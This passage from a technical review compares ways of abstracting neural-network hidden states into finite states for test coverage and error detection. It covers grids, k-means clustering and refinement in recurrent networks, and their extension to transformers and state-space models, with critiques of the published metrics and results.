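The two main papers, both by Du and colleagues, reach different conclusions about granularity. DeepCruiser concludes that finer grids distinguish inputs better, because altered recordings share fewer states with their originals and the link with word errors looks clearer. DeepStellar also finds that coverage is more sensitive on finer grids, but notes that a finer model does not necessarily detect adversarial samples better.

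A very fine grid separates even two spoken readings of the same sentence that the network transcribes identically, so lower overlap is not in itself better.

DeepStellar's figures for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, the recogniser that DeepCruiser tested, allow a more direct comparison. With three components, a finer grid did not strengthen the correlation between state similarity and transcript differences, which was −0.52 with ten intervals, −0.51 with 20 or 40, and −0.41 with 80.

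Keeping more components did help. Going from (3, 10) to (6, 10) strengthened the state correlation from −0.52 to −0.62 on this recogniser and from −0.39 to −0.54 on DeepSpeech 0.1.1. The (6, 10) grid also did much better than (3, 40) on the older recogniser, although it has more than twice as many states. The fourth to sixth components apparently contain information about the transcript that a finer division of the first three can't recover. This fits the concern that PCA with very few components discards directions that affect the output.

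The claim that coverage is more sensitive on finer grids is based on relative increases, which low starting scores inflate, as they did in DeepCruiser's guided tests. Adversarial recordings raised the speech recogniser's BSCov by 718% at (6, 20) and 9% at (3, 10), but the increases were much closer in percentage points, at 12.2 and 6.2.

For the digit classifier's transitions, the relative increase more than doubles, from 139% at (3, 5) to 299% at (3, 10), but the increase in percentage points hardly changes, from 44.6 to 45.2.

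Overall, the speech results favour a grid between the extremes, but the best one depends on the measure and the task. They don't support (3, 10) as a general default, even though Du and colleagues used it for both digit classifiers in their test-generation experiment.

### What to report with a coverage score

A coverage percentage is hard to interpret without k and m. Huang and colleagues ran DeepStellar's criteria on their own LSTM digit classifier and found that 100 seeds covered 45% of the states and 11% of the transitions. Du and colleagues reported 54.6% and 15.1% at (k, m) = (3, 10). Huang and colleagues do not give k and m with their comparison, so a reader can't tell whether their figures are lower because the seeds were less varied, the network behaved differently, or the grid was finer.

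The number of abstract states and transitions should be reported along with k and m, because the same configuration can produce models of very different sizes. At (6, 40), the speech recogniser has 81 times as many states as the digit classifier. Tuning the grid for each network does not lead to a standard size either. When Golshanrad and Faghih tuned the grid with DeepStellar's method, they got 7 states for one digit classifier and 187,660 for a network that recognises spoken commands.

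The profiling data also need a description that gives their source, the number of inputs and the total number of steps. A larger profile usually reaches more of the rare states, which adds to the total that a test set has to cover. The same tests on the same network can therefore score lower after a tester profiles more data.

A single new extreme vector moves a bound on its axis and widens every interval there, so two testers who both use ten intervals can have different cells. The rule for values at the bounds can also change the score directly. If the four uncovered states at (2, 5) each contain one extreme training vector, moving those vectors into the nearest ordinary cell would raise BSCov from 85.7% to 100%. To reproduce a score, another tester needs the principal axes, the numerical bounds, and the rule for values on or beyond those bounds.

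Reports of test-set size should give the number of hidden states as well as the number of inputs, since recordings vary in length. A set with N hidden states can cover at most N abstract states. For 100 digit images, with 2,800 hidden states, this limits BSCov to 3.6% at (3, 80), however varied the images are. Full state coverage of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 at (6, 40) would take at least 88 hours of speech, even if every 20-millisecond step reached a different state in the training region.

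## Clustering and refinement in place of a fixed grid

The grid's intervals are the same width wherever the hidden states lie, so one outlying training vector can leave nearly all the others in a single interval. With five clusters instead of five intervals, the outlier would probably get its own cluster, and the other vectors would be divided among the remaining four.

The usual clustering method, k-means, starts with K centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. Each cluster then serves as an abstract state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls sensitivity to a resolution chosen in advance a major drawback of grids, but k-means also needs the number of clusters in advance. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests using plenty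 of clusters, building an automaton from them, and then minimising it by merging states that behave identically.

According to *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, a grid is based on the assumption that hidden states in the same interval behave similarly, and clustering is based on the assumption that hidden states close together do. Neither method uses information about what the network does next, so both can merge two hidden states that lead to different answers.

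### The cost of clustering

In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues defend the grid on grounds of cost. They argue that k-means and kernel methods, which compare a new vector with stored training vectors, scale poorly to the large state spaces of language and speech networks. They give no timings, but it is easy to estimate the cost of k-means. Each pass compares every hidden state with every centre, so the number of multiplications is roughly

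hidden states × clusters × numbers per hidden state

DeepCruiser collected 44 million hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. Grouping them into 25 clusters would take about 2.3 trillion multiplications per pass, and using 3,291 clusters, the number of states on the (3, 20) grid, would take about 300 trillion. Projecting the same vectors onto three principal components takes 270 billion multiplications and is done only once.

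The objection is therefore fair for fine partitions, but it does not rule out clustering. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion operations a second could do the arithmetic for the larger pass in about a minute, although reading 720 gigabytes of vectors might take longer. A tester could also fit the clusters to a sample, as Du and colleagues did for PCA.

### How DeepCover forms its states

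Golshanrad and Faghih chose k-means for DeepCover so that the abstract states would follow the distribution of the hidden states. They ran the full training set through each network, collected the hidden states from every step, and clustered them all together.

Golshanrad and Faghih also used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to reduce the number of dimensions. LDA keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups, whereas PCA keeps those in which the hidden states vary most. They fitted LDA to the last hidden state of each training input, labelled with the network's prediction, and then applied the same directions to the earlier hidden states. This would lose any direction that matters halfway through an input but no longer separates the labels at the end. LDA can also find at most one direction fewer than there are labels, so with ten digits as labels it finds at most nine. It needs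 a fixed set of labels, which a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences does not have.

The paper is inconsistent about which method uses LDA. It first describes DeepCover's algorithm as applying k-means directly to the hidden states, and presents LDA as a way to improve DeepStellar's grid for a fairer comparison. A later passage describes DeepCover itself as using LDA.

K-means assigns every vector to its nearest centre, however far away, so on its own it would never place a test input outside the training region. Golshanrad and Faghih therefore set a distance limit r for each cluster at the edge, equal to the largest distance from its centre to its border with any neighbouring cluster. A test vector assigned to that cluster but farther than r from its centre creates a new abstract state.

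Suppose three clusters on a single axis have centres at 0, 4 and 10. The border between the last two is at 7, so the last cluster has r = 3. A test vector at 12 belongs to it, and one at 14 creates a new state. But r depends only on the centres, not on how far the training vectors spread. If the last cluster came from training vectors at 7.5, 8.5 and 14, its centre would still be 10, and rerunning the third training input would create a new state even though its vector helped form the cluster.

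### Purity, Richness, Goodness and Scale

To choose the number of clusters and compare methods, Golshanrad and Faghih defined four metrics. All four use only the last hidden state of each training input, which they call a final state. Let N be the number of training inputs, L the number of labels, and F the number of abstract states that contain at least one final state. For each abstract state, count the final states that have its most common predicted label. Then

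Purity = sum of these counts / N

Richness = N / F

Goodness = Purity¹⁰ × Richness

Scale = F / L

Purity falls when an abstract state mixes inputs with different predictions. Giving every input its own abstract state would make Purity perfect but the model useless, so Richness is higher when abstract states group more inputs together. A Scale below 1 means there are too few abstract states to tell the labels apart, and a high Scale means the model is more complicated than the labels require.

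The paper's example has seven final states, two labels, and four ways of dividing the space. Golshanrad and Faghih calculate some of the values, and the rest follow from the definitions:

| Partition | Abstract states with final states | Purity | Richness | Goodness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5/7 | 7/5 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 7/5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 7/3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
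| D | 2 | 1 | 7/2 | 3.5 | 1 |

A and B have the same number of occupied states, but A mixes the two labels in two of them. The tenth power reduces A's Goodness to about a thirtieth of B's. C and D separate the labels with fewer states, and D has only one per label.

Richness and Scale contain the same information once the data and labels are fixed, because Richness × Scale × L = N. Applied to the published tables, this identity gives 60,000 training images for the digit classifiers, as expected, but about 6,400 recordings for the speech data, while the paper lists 65,000.

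Goodness can rise despite a loss of Purity if there are fewer occupied states. Halving the number of occupied states doubles Richness, which offsets a fall in Purity of up to about 6.7%, since 0.933¹⁰ is about a half. The exponent of ten sets this trade-off, and Golshanrad and Faghih say that users can change it.

### The comparison with DeepStellar

Golshanrad and Faghih trained five networks, each with a recurrent layer of 64 numbers. Three classify MNIST digits, using an LSTM, a GRU and a simple recurrent network. The other two recognise eight spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", from the Mini Speech Commands data. For each network they compared DeepStellar's grid on PCA components, the same kind of grid on LDA components, and DeepCover's clusters:

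| Network | Method | Abstract states | Purity | Scale | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LSTM | PCA grid | 655 | 76% | 36.8 | 10.7 |
| | LDA grid | 496 | 90% | 11 | 183.6 |
| | Clusters | 25 | 93% | 2.4 | 1,236.7 |
| Digits, simple | PCA grid | 21 | 49% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| | LDA grid | 54 | 81% | 4.9 | 147.6 |
| | Clusters | 100 | 94% | 7.2 | 489 |
| Digits, GRU | PCA grid | 7 | 19% | 0.4 | 0 |
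| | LDA grid | 61 | 78% | 2.8 | 153 |
| | Clusters | 25 | 97% | 2 | 2,267.6 |
| Speech, LSTM | PCA grid | 187,660 | 99% | 561 | 1.2 |
| | LDA grid | 521 | 89% | 16 | 16.5 |
| | Clusters | 25 | 93% | 3.1 | 129 |
| Speech, GRU | PCA grid | 14 | 36% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| | LDA grid | 1,324 | 99% | 26 | 26.8 |
| | Clusters | 15 | 98% | 2 | 337 |

DeepCover has the highest Goodness on all five networks. Replacing PCA with LDA raised Goodness at least 14-fold, and replacing the LDA grid with clusters raised it between 3-fold and 15-fold. The change to LDA had the larger effect on every network, so using the labels to choose the directions seems to have mattered more than abandoning the grid.

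The PCA grids were also poor baselines. Golshanrad and Faghih say they tuned every method with their metrics, but both GRU grids have a Scale below 1, which they call unacceptable. A grid so fine that every training input ended in its own cell would have a Purity of 1, a Richness of 1, and therefore a Goodness of 1. That grid would be useless as a model, but it would score higher than the grids that scored 0 and 0.05, so those two can't have been the best available.

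A bigger problem is that a trivial partition would also score higher than DeepCover on Goodness. Sorting hidden states by the digit that the network's own output layer would choose gives ten abstract states, a Purity of 100% and a Goodness of 6,000, compared with DeepCover's best score of 2,267.6. Basic state coverage (BSCov) would then only count how many different digits the output layer would have chosen at some point during the tests. High Goodness shows that a partition preserves the final predictions, but it is no evidence that the partition separates the kinds of behaviour a tester needs to check.

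A second comparison depends less on these metrics. It uses the decision trees that Golshanrad and Faghih trained to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87 with DeepStellar's grids and 0.87 to 0.93 with DeepCover's clusters, and the clusters did better on every network, by 0.06 to 0.10. This is better evidence for clustering, although the most important feature in the tree is closely related to Purity. Even the seven-cell grid with a Goodness of 0 reached an AUROC of 0.80, so Goodness is a poor guide to how useful a partition is for finding errors.

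These experiments also don't settle whether clustering scales. Clustering the hidden states of a digit classifier into 25 groups takes about 2.7 billion multiplications per pass, roughly 110,000 times fewer than the larger DeepSpeech calculation above. Golshanrad and Faghih describe the running time as linear in the number of hidden states, but this assumes that the number of clusters is constant.

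### Coverage of final states

DeepCover's six coverage criteria consider only where an input ends. Golshanrad and Faghih reason that an input ending where no training input ended might reveal unexpected behaviour. Let S be the set of all abstract states from profiling, F_M the states in which training inputs end, and F_T the states in which test inputs end:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
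| NewFSCov | \|F_T − F_M\| / \|S − F_M\|, the share of the other abstract states in which a test ends |
| OutFSCov | \|F_T − S\|, the number of newly created states in which a test ends |
| BasicFSCov | \|F_T ∩ F_M\| / \|F_M\|, the share of training final states in which a test also ends |
| BasicLFSCov | The same share for pairs of a predicted label and a final state |
| WeightedBasicLFSCov | The same share of pairs, with each pair weighted by the number W of training inputs that produced it |
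| WeightedLFSCov | The sum of 1/(W + 1) over all pairs that the tests produce |

These criteria also work on a grid. In the running example, training traces A and C end in cell 21 and trace B ends in 12. Test D ends in 12 and test E in 21, so BasicFSCov is 2/2. Suppose the network answers "yes" for A and both tests, and "no" for B and C. Training then produces three pairs: yes in 21, no in 21 and no in 12. The tests produce only one of them, yes in 21, so BasicLFSCov is 1/3. Test D also produces a new pair, yes in 12, which basic state coverage cannot detect because training had already reached cell 12. The new pair adds 1/(0 + 1) to WeightedLFSCov and yes in 21 adds 1/(1 + 1), for a total of 1.5.

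Test E's visit to cell 20, outside the training region, does not affect any of the six scores because E did not end there. The criteria suit classifiers that give one answer at the end, but would suit a speech recogniser less well because it produces output at every step and often ends in silence.

NewFSCov has a more basic problem with so few clusters. The published Richness values imply that training inputs end in 24 of the 25 clusters for the LSTM digit classifier, so NewFSCov's denominator is 1. For both speech networks, they end in every cluster, so the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. Tests of the speech networks could still end in newly created states, but OutFSCov already counts those.

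### What the significance tests found

Golshanrad and Faghih applied their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to these six criteria and to five based on DeepStellar's. As before, they compared accuracy on whole test suites with accuracy in the covered areas. The counts below show on how many of the five networks the difference was significant:

| Criterion | With DeepStellar's grids | With DeepCover's clusters |
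|---|---|---|
| NewFSCov | 5 | 5 |
| OutFSCov | 4 | 5 |
| BasicFSCov | 3 | 3 |
| BasicLFSCov | 5 | 5 |
| WeightedBasicLFSCov | 5 | 5 |
| WeightedLFSCov | 1 | 3 |
| Basic state coverage | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted state coverage | 1 | 1 |
| States outside the training region | 4 | 5 |
| Basic transition coverage | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted transition coverage | 5 | 5 |

The paper's text lists BasicFSCov among the consistently significant criteria, but its tables show it as significant in only six of ten cases. Adding the predicted label raised this to all ten, which suggests that the abstract state and label together are more closely related to accuracy than the state alone.

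Clustering made little difference to these results. The grids gave 41 significant results out of 55 and the clusters gave 44, despite the very large gap in Goodness.

The test itself may explain part of the pattern, because it responds to any difference between two distributions, including a difference in spread. If a network is 95% accurate, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points on random suites of 1,000 inputs and about 7 points on random groups of ten. A criterion that selects only a few inputs per suite could therefore give a significant result even if those inputs were no harder than the rest. For basic state coverage, nearly every input visits some state in the training region, so the "covered" part may be almost the whole suite, leaving nothing to compare. Groups of equal size, drawn at random from each suite, would have been a better control.

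### Clusters compared with known automata

For digit and speech tasks, nobody knows which hidden states the network treats as equivalent. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, avoided this problem by training networks on 59 artificial languages, each defined by a known finite automaton. They ran every input through both the network and the automaton, which matched each hidden state to the correct automaton state. For LSTMs, they recorded both the hidden state h and the cell state c.

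They measured a cluster's ambiguity by the entropy of the automaton states in it:

ambiguity = −Σ p_q log p_q

Here p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to automaton state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the automaton has four states, and 80% of a cluster's vectors belong to one state and 20% to another, the cluster's ambiguity is 0.36. A cluster with vectors from only one state has an ambiguity of 0.

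Across 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy, k-means with eight times as many clusters as automaton states produced zero ambiguity in 58% of cases. The average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Clustering worked best on GRUs. Ambiguity fell as networks became more accurate during training, so the poorly trained networks that most need testing may be the hardest to cluster well.

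Muškardin and colleagues found that networks seem to represent one automaton state in several separate places, so an accurate partition needs many more clusters than the minimal automaton has states. DeepCover's Scale and Richness metrics penalise these extra clusters. Muškardin and colleagues report ambiguity and the number of clusters separately, because a combined score can rank a small, ambiguous partition above a larger, accurate one. Reporting the number is still essential because a method can have low ambiguity while abstracting very little. Mean shift, for example, had almost no ambiguity but sometimes found 1,500 clusters among 2,500 vectors.

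These networks are small and their languages are artificial, so the 58% figure can't be used as an estimate for speech recognisers. The result still shows that clustering can fail even when a correct finite set of states exists.

### Splitting states only where necessary

Refinement starts with a coarse partition and splits a state when it proves too coarse. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) begins with a single abstract state and uses the partition to look for inputs on which a proposed automaton and the network disagree. To split a state, it uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, to separate one hidden state from others. Each split adds exactly one abstract state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) report in the journal version, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks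 Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)*, that the procedure found words misclassified by networks that had seemed perfect.

In *Marble*, Du and colleagues refine the abstraction for robustness, which they define as the probability that changing one input element leaves the network's output the same. Their networks classify text, so a change means replacing a word with a synonym. Testing many replacements for each word takes too long while a system is running, so Marble tests them in advance on the training data and stores the average result for each pair of abstract state and abstract input.

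The loop works as follows:

1. Reduce the hidden states with PCA and put them all in one abstract state.
2. For every recorded hidden state and input word, sample synonyms and record how often the network gives each output.
3. For each pair of an abstract state and an abstract input, average these output distributions and measure how far the individual ones lie from the average.
4. If the mean squared distance exceeds a threshold θ, use k-means to divide the distributions into two groups, then train an SVM to separate the corresponding hidden states.
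5. Rebuild the model and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pair exceeds θ.

Step 4 clusters hidden states by how the network behaves rather than by their position in the hidden-state space. The SVM then finds a boundary in that space so that Marble can assign new vectors to clusters.

In the film-review example, the three hidden states that receive "the", "that" or "this" start in the same abstract state. When these words replace one another, the probabilities of the outputs 0 and 1 are (1/3, 2/3) for two of the hidden states and (2/3, 1/3) for the third. The average is (4/9, 5/9), and the mean squared distance from it is

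(2/81 + 2/81 + 8/81)/3 = 4/81

This error exceeds a threshold of 1/27, or 3/81, so Marble separates the third hidden state from the other two. Both new abstract states then have an error of 0.

Du and colleagues argue that the loop must end because there are finitely many recorded hidden states and every round adds abstract states. This assumes that the SVM always splits the group. It may fail to do so if two hidden states almost coincide but differ in robustness.

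They tested an LSTM and a GRU on each of three datasets: short news titles, Wikipedia comments that may be toxic, and film reviews averaging 256 words. As a baseline, they split states at random under the same stopping rule. For the LSTMs, the lowest and highest thresholds gave:

| Data | θ | States, Marble | States, random splits | Test transitions missing, Marble | Missing, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
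| News titles | 0.3 | 1,158 | 3,149 | 45.3% | 56.7% |
| News titles | 1.0 | 447 | 1,228 | 33.3% | 50.5% |
| Comments | 0.3 | 3,577 | 12,997 | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| Comments | 1.0 | 973 | 4,782 | 8.3% | 17.4% |
| Film reviews | 0.3 | 13,494 | 67,162 | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 3,541 | 23,510 | 16.8% | 38.9% |

Marble needed 15% to 37% as many states as random splitting, and its model missed fewer of the test set's transitions. It took longer, averaging about 40 minutes for the film reviews compared with 13 for random splits. That is still practical for millions of hidden states once PCA has reduced each one to 32 numbers. Du and colleagues did not compare Marble with a grid or with ordinary k-means, so the results show the value of choosing splits by robustness but not whether refinement improves on a well-chosen grid.

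The thresholds in the table don't fit the written stopping rule. With n possible outputs, the mean squared distance of probability distributions from their average can't exceed 1 − 1/n. The comment and review classifiers have two outputs, so their limit is 0.5, and a threshold of 1.0 should have stopped the loop with a single abstract state. The experiments must have used another scale for the error, perhaps a sum over hidden states instead of a mean. Anyone reproducing the model sizes would need to know which scale it was.

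Marble's robustness estimates identified vulnerable words. Replacing the word rated least robust changed the prediction for 20.1% of news titles, 9.4% of comments and 3.8% of reviews, compared with 11.7%, 3.0% and 1.7% for a randomly chosen word. The result for titles comes from only 42 sentences, because a slower method used for comparison could not finish the others.

### What refinement for coverage would need

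A partition refined for robustness may not suit coverage. Two hidden states can be equally sensitive to synonyms even when they arise from quite different sentences, one of which the network processes correctly and the other wrongly. Marble may keep both in the same abstract state, so a test that reaches the first also counts as covering the second.

For coverage, two hidden states belong in the same abstract state if testing one makes testing the other unnecessary. The most direct approach would be to group them by failure rate. A tester could continue the input from each hidden state in many ways, check the answers, and split an abstract state whenever the failure rates inside it differed too much. This would take many runs because failures are rare. Estimating a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 continuations per hidden state. Covering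 all the recorded hidden states of a digit classifier would take about 670 million runs, each of which needs a correct label. The resulting partition would also reflect the kinds of failure used to build it, so a different set of faults would be needed to test whether it helps find new ones.

An easier target comes from automata theory, where two input prefixes are Nerode-equivalent if every continuation leads to the same result for both. A tester could feed the same sample of continuations to two hidden states in a cell and split the cell if the outputs differed. This needs no correct labels, and it directly tests the assumption behind grids and clusters that states in the same cell behave alike. But it would not separate correct from incorrect behaviour. It might also split cells endlessly in a speech recogniser, where tiny differences in output scores are normal. The tester would therefore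 have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Whichever target the tester chooses, refinement has to finish before scoring begins. If a new test could split a state, the number of states to cover would grow during testing. Adding that test could then lower the score, which would violate the first of Kim and colleagues' conditions for a coverage criterion. Two test sets would also be comparable only if the tester scored both on the same finished partition.

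## Applying the abstraction to transformers and other sequence models

A transformer has no hidden state like a recurrent network's. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. A tester can still put these vectors in order, treat them as a trace and divide their space into cells, but a cell is less useful for predicting what the network will do next than it is in a recurrent network.

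### The history outside the latest vector

An LSTM can use earlier words only through the vectors it carries forward, whereas a transformer can attend to earlier tokens directly. If a story begins "My sister moved to Oslo", a transformer's vector for a full stop forty words later need not record where she lives, because the network can attend to "Oslo" when a later sentence requires it.

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) models text generation as a Markov chain and takes this into account:

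(Hₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) = f(Hₜ, yₜ), with Hₜ = (h₀, h₁, …, hₜ)

Here yₜ is the latest token and hᵢ is the vector from step i. The state is the whole list of vectors, not just the last one. For the language model Llama-7b, the outputs of all 32 layers total 131,072 numbers per token, so after 1,000 tokens the list holds about 131 million numbers. The list grows at every step, so the chain never returns to an earlier state within a single text.

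A Markov chain over the latest vector alone avoids the growing list but discards the history. Grids over recurrent hidden states also break the Markov property, but smaller cells reduce the problem there. Smaller cells can't solve it for a transformer, because two texts can have nearly the same latest vector and very different earlier ones. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses the space of these vectors in place of a recurrent network's state space, and must handle a related problem, non-deterministic transitions, before it can extract a finite automaton.

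Basic state coverage (BSCov) and basic transition coverage (BTCov) can still be computed, but testing one text that reaches a cell is weaker evidence of how the model will handle the next text that reaches it than it would be in a recurrent network.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba do carry a state of fixed size. In their general form, the update is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

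where Mamba computes B and C, among other parameters, from the input. The output depends on earlier tokens only through h, so the original method applies almost unchanged.

The main obstacle is the size of the state. According to *GHOST* (2026), each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of 64 × 64 × 128 numbers, or 2.1 megabytes, and the 48 layers together hold about 100 megabytes. The full state has 12,288 times as many numbers as the hidden state of DeepSpeech 0.3.0. Saving it for 44 million steps, as many as Du and colleagues collected for DeepCruiser, would take about 4.4 petabytes. A tester could instead profile one of a layer's 64 heads, whose state has 8,192 numbers, twice as many as DeepSpeech 0.1.1's hidden state.

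Besides its recurrent state, Mamba-2 carries forward the state of a short convolution over the last four tokens, as *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) points out. The convolution's state stays much more stable than the recurrent state over long texts, so leaving it out of the profile probably matters less than leaving out an LSTM's cell state.

Testers have good reason to check whether inputs take such a model outside its training region. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) hypothesize that these models often fail on texts longer than those in training because long texts produce distributions of states that training never reached. They call this the "unexplored states hypothesis". In a small Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

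They then trained models for 500 more steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, starting each text from the final state of another text. Models trained on 2,000-token texts could then handle 128,000 tokens. The retrained model's states were larger than before at almost every position, so the problem was that the original training had not included such states, rather than that their values were large.

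This is the strongest support so far for the idea behind boundary coverage, although Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not divide the states into cells or score a test set. It also suggests that a simple first test to add is a text much longer than any in training.

### LUNA

Song, Xie and colleagues brought the abstract model to transformers in *LUNA*. They record the outputs of the transformer's layers, reduce them with PCA, and divide the result in one of two ways:

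| Partition | Principal components | Size | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per axis | Windows of 1, 2 or 3 steps |
| Clusters | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | k-means or a Gaussian mixture |

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a combination of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Grouping up to three successive vectors into a window restores a little of the missing history.

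LUNA fits either a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) or a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the abstract states. In an HMM, an unobserved state can change at each step and produces the abstract state that the tester sees. Counting the choice of 100, 200 or 400 unobserved states, there are 180 settings in all.

LUNA uses these models to detect abnormal behaviour, not to measure tests. For false answers and faulty code, it gives each abstract state a score based on the correctness of the answers that passed through it, then averages the scores along a new answer. For adversarial inputs and sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, it averages the transition probabilities instead. The results, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, were:

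| Task | Language model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
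| Faulty code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Poor code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Poor code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The means are biased upward because they include only the settings in which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal examples. For false answers on Alpaca, that leaves about 36 of the 180 settings. The best values are also biased upward because they were selected from many settings, and HumanEval has only 164 problems.

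As with DeepStellar, the best granularity depended on the task. For detecting false answers from Alpaca, a grid with 125 possible cells matched the best result, while the best grid for detecting adversarial inputs to the same model had over a hundred billion. Nearly all of those cells must have been empty, since the adversarial data contain 11,484 texts. In a separate experiment, the grid's AUROC rose as the cells became smaller and then fell to 0.5, while clustering worked best with around 1,000 clusters.

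LUNA also has 12 measures of an abstract model's quality. Six concern the model's structure, such as how much it compresses the data and how easily small changes move a vector to another state, and six concern the scores attached to states. One of the latter, preciseness, measures how well those scores match individual examples. Its correlation with AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00, which is unsurprising because both depend on how well the model fits the same labels.

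One of the structural measures, called coverage, is nearly the reverse of BSCov. It divides the number of unseen abstract states or transitions in the test data by the number in the model, and lower is better. For a grid, a state counts as unseen only if it lies outside the grid, so cell 20 in the running example would not count, even though no training trace reached it. The measure's correlation with AUROC ranged from −0.33 to 0.42 across tasks, so it did not reliably predict detection performance either.

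### Whether later detectors need the transitions

LUNA's five best settings for every task all used a plain Markov chain. *PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used similar models to detect false answers, but found that HMMs did better than plain chains. On TruthfulQA, HMMs had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for plain chains. The difference was smaller on HaluEval, where HMMs scored 0.71 to 0.75 and plain chains 0.62 to 0.69.

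An HMM could in principle remember earlier steps that the current cell does not record, which would help with the missing history. But PoLLMgraph's prediction formula doesn't use this ability. To simplify the calculation, Zhu and colleagues replace the probability of each unobserved state given the previous one with its probability given only the label y, which is true or false. The formula then reduces to

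Pr(y | o₁, …, oₙ) ∝ Pr(y) · ∏ₜ Σₛ Pr(s | y) · Pr(oₜ | s)

where oₜ is the abstract state at step t and s runs over the unobserved states. Shuffling the abstract states would leave the result unchanged. Transitions still influence how the HMM is fitted, but its high scores are not evidence that their order in a new answer matters.

The grid performed well in these experiments. With an HMM, grids and Gaussian mixtures differed by at most 0.03 in either direction. With a plain chain on TruthfulQA, the mixtures were better by 0.03 to 0.08.

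Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, tested states and transitions separately. ReGA detects harmful requests and answers. It takes vectors from the middle layer of a language model, keeps eight principal components and groups them into 32 clusters. It then scores the last three abstract states by how often they occur in safe text, and the transitions between them by their probability in safe text. Averaged over six language models, the AUROC was:

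| Score | Requests only | Requests with answers |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Transitions | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.985 |

Transitions therefore added information even with a very small model. The test is fairly easy, though, because safe and harmful examples come from different collections, which a detector could partly tell apart by style. On four other harmful collections, ReGA recognised 87% of examples on average at one of its suggested thresholds, but only 53% on Koala, the weakest of the six models.

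High detection scores also don't measure how much the vectors add to what is visible in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined the available output information into a strong detector. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones.

A method can also work without dividing the space into cells. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, locate the first error in a chain of reasoning from seven geometric features of the moves between continuous vectors. Computing these features requires labels, so they trained an LSTM to work without labels, but its performance collapsed on data unlike its training set. Like LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA, their method is for detection only.

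### Whole reasoning steps as states

Some recent work builds its chains over steps of written reasoning instead of tokens. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) summarises the token vectors in each step, groups the summaries with k-means and estimates a Markov chain over the clusters. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses the same method and interprets the clusters as activities such as framing a problem or checking an intermediate result. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) connects clusters in the order that the model visits them and measures properties of the resulting graph, such as cycles and diameter. All three papers use the clusters to analyse reasoning, not to measure test coverage.

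A tester would find such states easier to interpret than cells of token vectors, because a transition from "calculate" to "check" describes something a person can look for in the text. But the network can use every earlier step, so the current state still leaves out history that can affect the output.

The states also depend on more choices than they do in recurrent networks. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) objects that k-means clusters have no intrinsic meaning for the network's dynamics. It adds that the graph changes with the layer, how the text is split into steps, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training. Anyone reporting a coverage score would need to specify all of these, and scores from two versions of a model would not be directly comparable.

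### A substitute for the training region

The denominator of BSCov comes from the training data, which developers of large language models often keep private. Even with access to the data, profiling would take a lot of computation, since running a model once over its training data takes roughly a third as much as training it.

LUNA and ReGA use small task-specific datasets instead. This is reasonable for detection, but it changes what "outside the training region" means for coverage. The network may have reached a cell millions of times in training even if the sample never visited it. Boundary coverage then measures distance from the sample rather than from what the network has learned.

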